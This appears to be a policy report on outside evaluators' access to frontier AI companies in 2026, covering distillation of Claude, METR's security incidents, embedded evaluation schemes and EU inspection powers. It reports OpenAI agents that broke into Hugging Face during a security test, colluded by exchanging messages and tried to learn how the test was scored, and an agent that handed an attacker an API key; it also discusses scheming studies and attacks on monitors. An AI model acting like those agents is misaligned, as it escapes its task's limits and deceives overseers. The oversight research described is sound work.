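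Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so according to its report the companies bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Some of the prompts attributed to DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces training data for a reasoning model. Others asked Claude to grade answers, so it could serve as a reward model.

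The alleged scale of distillation grew over the summer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, lists distillation among seven kinds of misuse. Anthropic now accused seven Chinese companies of it. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, peaking at nearly three million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

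China rejects the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Still, the evidence that somebody collected Claude's answers on a large scale seems fairly strong. Anthropic says it matched some accounts to named researchers at DeepSeek, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. But Anthropic only outlined its methods and did not publish the records, so outsiders must largely trust its attributions.

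The size of the accused companies' gains is much less clear. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not give a precise figure, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about the September disclosures. The agencies nevertheless call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development.

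That is hard to reconcile with the DeepSeek figure. At 5,000 tokens each, 150,000 exchanges come to 750 million tokens, while Ai2 trained even its seven-billion-weight Olmo 3 model on 5.9 trillion. The comparison does not rule out a large effect, because a small amount of well-chosen text late in training can matter a great deal, as Olmo 3's mathematics scores showed. The DeepSeek figure also covers only the exchanges Anthropic detected on its own service. The agencies' advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. Later versions of V3 might explain this, though the advisory does not include that explanation.

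Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that many people accuse the American companies making this complaint of training on other people's work without permission. The criticism is fair, but it has little bearing on the safety concern. Anthropic argues that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that the copy's developer may then publish its weights. If so, distillation spreads dangerous abilities further than a hosted model would, and takes less computing than developing them from scratch on a public grant.

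### Do vetted researchers add to the risk?

Anthropic says that fraudsters most often set up accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has tightened checks on all three. This is the best evidence that research access can make copying easier, although the people involved were impostors rather than researchers whom the company had properly identified.

An ordinary research grant is also small. If an exchange costs one cent, $1,000 of credits buys 100,000 exchanges. Matching the traffic attributed to Alibaba would take about 1,500 such grants, but a campaign the size of DeepSeek's would take only two, so a spending limit is not complete protection. However, a copier could buy the same access as a paying customer without applying for a grant. Account checks also don't stop people from buying logs of legitimate users' conversations, which Tom's Hardware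 reports foreign companies have been doing.

When researchers get more access than customers do, each exchange with the model is more useful to a thief. A model's written-out reasoning is among the things copiers most want, and a helpful-only version would answer questions that the public model refuses. A company therefore has good reason to check carefully who receives such access and to cap how much they use it.

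Measures against copying may harm researchers more than researchers harm the companies. To detect copying, Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive prompts about one narrow ability, sent from many coordinated accounts. Apart from the many accounts, an evaluation looks the same. Schreiber and Goldstein evaluated more than a million responses to study one kind of misbehaviour, and an automated auditor can hold hundreds of similar conversations in parallel.

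The agencies advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect copying. If a company mistook a researcher for a copier, she would publish results about answers the public never sees, with no way of knowing it. Goyal and colleagues found that an auditor needs access to a model's internals to catch a developer who swaps the model's answers. Most researchers lack this access, so companies that follow the agencies' advice should exempt researchers who register their work in advance.

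### Evaluators as a target

Few outsiders have had deeper access than METR, an American non-profit that tests what AI models can do. By June 2026 it had worked with the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). A single break-in at METR could therefore expose secrets from all four companies.

METR (2026) disclosed two incidents in August. In one, from March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine behind a login page. A flaw in the app's AI-written code silently switched the login off, leaving the machine open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and got an API key by asking one of the agents for it, then used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks.

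METR did not notice sooner because its own experiments use so many credits that its staff were used to error messages about usage limits. The developer had donated the credits, so METR received no bill and the key had no spending cap. The key worked only for models that were already public, and the researcher had no access to anything sensitive.

The May incident came closer to a serious leak. METR learned from a tip-off that hackers were probing its systems and trying to trick its staff, apparently for money and perhaps for access to unreleased models. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public viewer for test transcripts made it possible to read unpublished results. METR had meant the viewer's database to hold only harmless material, but it mistakenly included some output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher reported the bug. The hackers had tried the same entry point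 in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any private data.

METR's account is unusually frank, but METR is describing itself, and it made minor wording changes after showing the post to some of the companies it works with. Credits and transcripts were at risk. METR says it holds sensitive material that includes details of how companies design and train their models, but it does not list weights. Someone who stole everything on that list could have learned trade secrets or run a private model until the company cancelled the key, but could not have kept a copy of the model.

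### A framework for the risks

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, tries to map these dangers systematically. It draws on three workshops and consultations that involved 39 experts, and Google supported the project. The framework rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of harm. A few of its ratings are below.

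| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Reconstruction of the developer's methods | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send questions and read answers | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Change the internals, including by fine-tuning | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| See the training data | Not rated | High | Low | High |

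Hurel and colleagues stress that every kind of access carries risk, and that stolen passwords and accounts left open after a project make the other risks worse. METR's March incident, which began with the least sensitive kind of key, supports both points.

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Several of the threats are hypothetical, and most of the real cases they cite did not involve evaluators. In the closest case, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers as a file in 2023, and it soon appeared on a file-sharing network. Structured access is meant to prevent this kind of leak. None of their cases shows an evaluator copying a model that a company was hosting.

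The row on changing a model's internals also combines kinds of access that should be treated separately. An evaluator who could edit the weights that the public uses would be very dangerous. But fine-tuning a private copy on the company's servers affects no one else, and the company can delete the copy afterwards. The high rating is therefore a poor argument against the fine-tuning access that helped most in the sandbagging game.

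### What the safeguards cost

Hurel and colleagues list protective measures for each risk but do not estimate how much those measures would hinder an evaluation. The effects described below are partly inferred from how evaluators work.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What it costs the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Approved devices only | Stolen passwords, badly secured personal machines | Delay before new tools or staff can start |
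| Work at the company's offices | Copying of weights and documents | Travel, fewer people, less privacy from the company |
| Logging and review of sessions | Misuse that nobody notices at the time | The company can see what the evaluator suspects |
| Background checks | Dishonest insiders | Delay, and the exclusion of people without an institution behind them |
| Access that expires | Forgotten accounts | No repeat of a test after publication |
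| Secure enclaves | Copying of weights | Engineering work, and limits on improvised experiments |

METR already uses several of these, and described them in February, before either incident (METR, 2026). Staff can reach most of its services only from approved devices, the organisation collects logs from most of its platforms, and outside experts test its security at least once a year. It refers to each unreleased model by an animal codename, and only the people evaluating a model can see its output. Restricting access limits the damage from any one mistake, but it also prevents colleagues who might recognise something odd in a transcript from reading it.

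Delay matters because evaluations are short. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026. If background checks and new laptops had taken up one of those weeks, the evaluator would have lost a third of the working time. Companies could avoid this by approving evaluators once a year, before there is a model to test.

Secure enclaves are the most ambitious of these measures. An enclave is a part of a processor that encrypts its contents so that even the machine's owner can't read them, and it can prove which program it is running. In principle, a company could put its weights and an auditor's test program in an enclave, so that the auditor could not copy the weights and the company could not watch the tests. Keeping the tests private would remove the main drawback of logging.

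There is little evidence that enclaves would work in practice. Hurel and colleagues recommend them for access to weights and make developers responsible for providing them, but they do not report an evaluation that used one. Someone would have to show that an enclave can run a very large model at a useful speed, and that auditors can do more in it than run a program the company has approved in advance. Much research on models' insides involves trying something, looking at the result and changing the program, so a slow approval step would remove much of the benefit of white-box access.

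Even a perfectly secure enclave has to let results out. Carlini and colleagues assumed that OpenAI's service leaked nothing except its answers, and the answers were enough to recover a layer of the model. An enclave would therefore also need a limit on how much data leaves it, like the one Bau proposed for closed models on NDIF.

An enclave would not have prevented either of METR's incidents, because one involved a key on a personal machine and the other a database connected to a public website. METR's remedies were ordinary: spending alerts, a security review before researchers publish an app, and separate systems for public and private material. These measures don't reduce the depth of an evaluation, so companies should require them before restricting what evaluators may examine.

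Expiring access is harder to reconcile with good research. Hurel and colleagues want credentials to end automatically with the project, but the researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed wanted old models to remain available. A company can do both if it cancels the credentials when the project ends, keeps the model, and promises to issue new credentials when someone needs to repeat the test.

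## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting small teams of outside evaluators work inside the companies, with access to some of the systems that staff use. Until then, METR and similar groups had mostly tested models through an API and read the documents the companies agreed to send. Evaluators working inside a company may see how it trains, tests and monitors its models, which a grant of computing time cannot show them. The two companies offer very different terms, and each decides whom to let in.

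### The Hugging Face investigation

In July, AI agents from OpenAI (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, while taking a computer security test. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, come in to investigate.

They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, after noticing gaps in the transcripts of what the agents had written and done. They received a more complete set only on the last visit, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express. In August they reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to work separately but had been exchanging messages and files, and seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face could see the break-in from its own side,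 but the agents' messages and reasoning were in OpenAI's records.

The three investigators worked for six days, which was too little time to read everything. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", Mother Jones reported. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

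OpenAI also redacted non-public information from the report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, praised the access they eventually got, and said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their decisions about drafting, editing and redacting. Brundage and colleagues had warned of this kind of pressure in general terms, and the investigators described experiencing it. It seems to have affected the report's tone more than its substance, though readers can't compare the drafts.

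### The September promises

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and publish their key findings "without editorial control". The same day Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised evaluators "employee-like access" at his company. OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that month that included independent evaluation.

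On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. They said Anthropic had begun to give way by 8 October. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch the embedded teams at work and banning people embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time. The ban would be a loss for a group like METR, which works with most of the leading companies and can compare them.

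Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was only redacting confidential information, not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions. OpenAI's position in October was a concession, because in June its communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

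More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to CNA.

METR's detailed proposals cover how badly a developer's AI agents might misbehave, whether they could get away with it, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out the last two. Mother Jones reported that, to study how badly agents might misbehave, METR wanted outside researchers to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying the same question.

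### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its scheme on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would show this material to evaluators, who would publish their evidence and conclusions.

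The scheme has three tiers, as CNA describes them:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, and they can challenge the redactions in public.
3. Those in the third tier have access much like an employee's, with similar rights to publish.

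METR is the only group in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic equipment and office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The six have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

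Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question a redaction in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. METR promised to describe the limits on its work in its report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

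SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic may give it more access afterwards. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, will test models and check whether they behave as intended. Anthropic has also begun talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. In October, Anthropic's arrangements with groups other than METR were still at an early stage and gave them narrower access and weaker publication rights.

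A company can reasonably give an unfamiliar evaluator less access at first. But limiting what she can investigate and requiring approval before she publishes are separate restrictions, and only the first has much to do with security. An evaluator who has seen very little has few secrets to leak, so the company has less reason to require approval of her text.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each agreement has its own terms.

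Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has the broadest assignment. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models try to undermine the measures meant to keep them or their successors under control. OpenAI has given them four claims to test:

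- training did not reward this behaviour;
- demanding tests do not bring it out;
- models have not tried it during internal use;
- if a model planned it, its reasoning would give it away.

In the first stage, Apollo will get access to selected models, including unreleased ones, as well as training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of behaviour flagged by monitoring systems. It will also be able to talk with researchers. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, according to the AI newsletter thezvi.

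Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December examining the tests that OpenAI uses to look for deception and similar faults after the main training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. The team can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and read the reasoning the models write before answering. It will also see many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and some of OpenAI's written arguments for a model's safety.

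Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report. Transluce can also take disputes to that committee. The two organisations plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models.

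METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. It can sample the model's checkpoints, read what the model did in training and in tests, and see the monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitoring system, but they have not settled the scope.

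Goodfire builds tools for examining the internals of AI models. Its researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training to find and fix faults. They will share their findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers and publish some of them. This may be one of the first times outsiders have tried white-box methods on a closed model. The work looks more like consulting than an audit, because the results go first to the people building the model.

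### The schemes compared

| | Anthropic, 15 October | OpenAI, 16 November |
|---|---|---|
| Outside groups | METR, SecureBio and Faculty | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| People and time | Six METR staff | Six Apollo staff for four months; Transluce for six weeks |
| Deepest access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk assessment teams have | Selected models, checkpoints, data and monitoring records, agreed separately with each group |
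| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR | Apollo can talk freely only to approved staff, and can ask for others |
| What stays closed | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | Internal messages, and whatever else falls outside each agreed scope |
| Redactions | Narrow ones, which METR can challenge in public | Confidential information; Apollo and Transluce can say how this affected their conclusions |
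| Further limits on publishing | SecureBio needs approval | Nothing from Transluce on internal-only models; nothing from Apollo's talks with staff that neither OpenAI nor other evidence confirms |
| Payment | METR takes none; Anthropic pays Accenture | Transluce takes none |

METR's agreement with Anthropic comes much closer to what both companies promised than OpenAI's arrangements do. OpenAI gives outsiders the evidence needed for a specific question, while Anthropic gives METR access more like an employee's. However, Goodfire may see further into a model's workings at OpenAI than METR can at Anthropic, because Anthropic doesn't share the architecture.

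Brundage and colleagues proposed assurance levels for audits, which offer another way to compare the agreements. METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol was close to their lowest level, since METR had API access and a questionnaire that OpenAI had filled in. METR's work at Anthropic meets most of the next level's requirements, including months of work, internal documents and staff interviews. Apollo's four months of work could reach that level for its own subject. Transluce has the right material for that level, but six weeks is short. None of these arrangements comes near the third level.

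### Narrow scopes and approved contacts

Critics objected mostly to OpenAI's terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. She also said that none of the assessors had access to Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message one another. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list gets in touch, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

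OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and ask OpenAI to confirm things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

As OpenAI says, there is no agreed standard for embedded work. METR had published proposals a month earlier, however, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR covers less than METR proposed. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published minimum conditions for outside evaluations in general, and Transluce will use these conditions to document its terms.

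A narrow assignment can still be productive. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new weaknesses. But OpenAI largely chose the questions. The thezvi newsletter points out that none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents like the one at Hugging Face, but its agreement doesn't include that. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If he is roughly right, outsiders have examined only a small part of the problem in detail.

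The limits on contact matter for a similar reason. An employee who knows of a problem that nobody has asked about can't tell Apollo without OpenAI learning that she approached it. If she tells an approved contact, Apollo can't publish what it hears unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds other evidence. This is a reasonable rule against hearsay, and Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something, but the rule lets OpenAI decide which of its employees' statements count.

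### The dismissed researchers

OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with the Hugging Face investigators. According to the thezvi newsletter, OpenAI said it dismissed them for some form of improper information-sharing in work with outsiders. The newsletter adds that this could make other employees afraid to talk to assessors, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

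All three regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, the technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the attack, called that promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors really have employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Mikita Balesni wrote that in the week he left, he watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

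These former employees are in a dispute with the company, but their account fits the published terms. Korbak's distinction also explains why access to messages and colleagues matters so much. An assessor with a fixed list of documents can check what is on it, but an employee also notices what is missing because she hears about tests that went badly or runs that somebody stopped. The Hugging Face investigators found the gaps in their transcripts themselves, but they would have had to work from incomplete records if they had kept to the two days they had planned.

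### Who chooses and who pays

Both companies choose their own evaluators. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff, whom it can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally, but it pays Accenture for its work. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). A single client is unlikely to make a firm as large as Accenture financially dependent, but Faculty still has an ordinary commercial reason to want the contract renewed.

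According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for risk assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It can afford this because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Few other groups have the backers they would need to do the same.

Taking no money doesn't remove the pressure on evaluators. METR staff were not working for a fee, but they still worried about how their Hugging Face report would affect developers' willingness to let outsiders in. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anybody says so. A common fund would deal with payment, but the companies would still decide who got access. To remove that pressure, an outside body would have to choose the evaluators as well as pay them.

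A separate worry, which applies to Anthropic too, is that the teams are too small. Anthropic compared its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said that large banks get whole teams and decades of established procedure, while six people with an employee's access would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Krell sells security services, so he has some interest in calling for larger audits. Still, the point is fair, and readers should treat anything METR doesn't mention as unexamined rather than safe.

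### Four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's published findings about Anthropic so far come from arrangements that were more limited and predate October's employee-like access. Anthropic publishes risk reports that lay out its case for how dangerous its models are. METR's reviews of parts of several reports show what private evidence can add.

| Review | Subject | Private evidence METR received | Result |
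|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage people's work or safeguards | The unredacted report, an internal critique, written answers and staff interviews | Anthropic and METR both revised their documents several times |
| March 2026 | The same risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | Five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions | METR found the evidence generally clear, with some exceptions |
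| May 2026 | Risks from AI doing AI research, in the February report | The March material, among other evidence | METR thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| November 2026 | The same subject in the August report | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought models might already have crossed a warning threshold |

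In the first review, METR's access led to changes in Anthropic's own document. METR (2025) followed up on the arguments in Anthropic's drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, and both sides then made revisions. This makes the final report more reliable, but it also makes METR partly a contributor to the text it is judging. METR described the process in an appendix, which is the right way to handle that.

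Ordinary readers could not judge what Anthropic had left out of the public version, but METR (2026) saw the five redacted passages and discussed the redactions in its March review. Someone who distrusts Anthropic but trusts METR therefore has some reason to think that the redactions do not hide an inconvenient fact.

METR's criticism in May was blunter. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff use its models. METR (2026) thought the survey offered little evidence about the overall risk because of its small size, broad questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do the whole job. Expertise probably mattered more here than access, since anyone who knew the sample and the questions could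 have raised most of these objections.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. The threshold is meant to trigger precautions before the danger arrives, so it matters whether the company or an outsider decides if a model has crossed it.

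### How fast is Anthropic speeding up?

METR published the evidence for that judgement the same day in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had worked on the question at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The work took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an online summary. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on how much computing it used for different kinds of training, its own analyses, and forecasts for future models.

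The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. If the index rose by *g* points a year before October 2025 and by *r* points a year afterwards, then METR's estimate is

*r* / *g* ≈ 1.9

with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate Anthropic made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in a single year. Taking everything into account, most of the METR staff on the project thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with a clear measure of success. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

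The next question is why. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training computing faster than before, which would have been the obvious explanation. Bot Mutiny reports that METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is going twice as fast as it used to, the extra speed equals the whole of its old speed. On the simplest reading, without AI's help it would be going at

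1 + (1 − 0.8) × 1 = 1.2

times the old rate. METR called the 80% substantially uncertain, and thought that other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

There are good reasons to be cautious about all these numbers. When METR included models from every developer, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's early scores were unusually low, which would make any later rise look steeper. The benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can check. Part of the evidence for AI's contribution comes from interviews and surveys of Anthropic's employees. METR had criticised this kind of evidence in May, and it acknowledges that these answers are hard to interpret.

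The private evidence most clearly affected METR's own opinions. Its staff thought beforehand that a marked acceleration would be surprising, since research tends to get harder as the easy gains run out. They found no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing would stop progress in the next year. But their view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave them more detailed information, so they were not confident in it. A shorter visit could well have led them to the wrong conclusion.

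### What readers cannot check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its overall conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. METR says readers therefore have to rely on its judgement much more than they ideally would.

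Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would give others a "roadmap" for going faster. This is a good argument for keeping the details from the public, but a weaker one for keeping them from a second evaluator. If Anthropic asked another group to make its own estimate from the same material under the same rules, readers would have two independent judgements and competitors would learn nothing new.

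METR also had to trust the scores, computing figures and forecasts that Anthropic gave it. It could notice a weak argument or an inconsistency between figures, but it would have had trouble noticing a document that nobody mentioned. Nothing suggests that Anthropic deliberately held anything back, and a company trying to hide its acceleration would be unlikely to have let METR publish that finding. The six staff with employee-like access can more easily notice omissions, because they can look around without asking for each document.

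### Could outside compute have produced these findings?

A researcher with a modest budget for API credits could have reproduced a little of this. She could run public benchmarks on every Claude model that Anthropic sells, plot the scores against the release dates and see whether the line had become steeper. She would probably notice a doubling of the slope eventually, but later than METR did, because she would have no scores for unreleased models. METR's reviews also draw on its own tests of released models, which need only access and tokens.

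Credits to use Anthropic's models would not have shown an outside evaluator why scores were rising faster. Anthropic might have been spending more on each training run, its researchers might have had better ideas, or AI might have been doing more of their work. METR needed Anthropic's computing records to set aside the first explanation, and interviews and internal analyses to weigh the others. Having all of Isambard-AI for a year wouldn't have helped the evaluator either. She could have trained many models and learned how quickly her own group improved them, but not how quickly Anthropic was improving its models.

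Computing power could help outsiders check how far to trust surveys of the kind that Anthropic and METR both used. They could give researchers a set of machine learning problems, let half of the researchers use AI tools, and compare the difference in what the two halves achieved with how much the researchers thought the tools had helped. The experiment would still measure different people using publicly available models.

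The Hugging Face investigation depended even more on access, since the evidence consisted of records of one event on OpenAI's computers. The same is true of the five missing passages in Anthropic's report. METR's work on Anthropic's acceleration took little more than half a year of one person's time, so a lack of money or hardware had not prevented anyone from doing it sooner.

Computing power from outside a company would become useful once evaluators were inside. METR used the free tokens from Anthropic mostly to analyse data, and the Hugging Face investigators had to rely on AI agents that made mistakes. An evaluator who brought her own processors and an open-weight model could analyse a company's transcripts without using that company's models. The company would have to allow her machine into the building, and the machine would have to stay there with the transcripts on it.

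## Laws that fund compute or require access: the EU, California and Illinois

Anthropic and OpenAI decided which outside evaluators got access to their models in 2026, and on what terms. Legislatures can limit that choice by requiring companies to give outsiders access or hire auditors. They can also fund computing power, which lets researchers work without the companies' cooperation. These measures help different people, and few directly benefit ordinary researchers.

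The European Union has gone furthest in requiring access. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

### The Commission's power to open a model

Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting a board of member states. It can do this if a company's written answers leave doubt about whether the company is obeying the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for a danger that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. An alert from a panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation of systemic risk.

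The Commission can then request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including its source code. It must give its reasons and a deadline, and a company that fails to provide access risks a fine. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the limit at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so for a company with turnover *T* the maximum is

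max(0.03 × *T*, €15 million)

and the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) interprets "technical means" broadly. The Commission can ask for access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's state while using it. It can also ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. By comparison, METR's agreement with Anthropic, which provides the deepest access that a company has offered voluntarily, excludes the model's architecture.

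Two other provisions deal with problems that evaluators have had with companies. The Commission can make a company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that they can avoid revealing what they suspect. It can also set a minimum speed and capacity for the service, so that a company can't technically comply by providing an interface too slow to use. This in effect makes the company supply the computing power for its own inspection.

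The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It can hold an open call, keep a standing list or choose members of its scientific panel. It must consider whether a candidate shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether the candidate has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The company can object that an expert lacks the required independence or skill, but the Commission decides.

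A researcher can examine a model under Article 92 only as one of the Commission's experts, a role she must apply for, and she then works on the Commission's questions rather than her own. She has to keep sensitive information confidential, and the regulation gives her no right to publish. The article gives the public a well-equipped inspector but does very little for independent research.

The power also carries a risk, because a copy of the weights given to the Commission or an expert could be stolen. The regulation requires the Commission to check an expert's security before appointing them, but it doesn't require anyone to keep the weights on the company's servers. The Commission could avoid most of this risk by examining the model on those servers whenever the question allows it.

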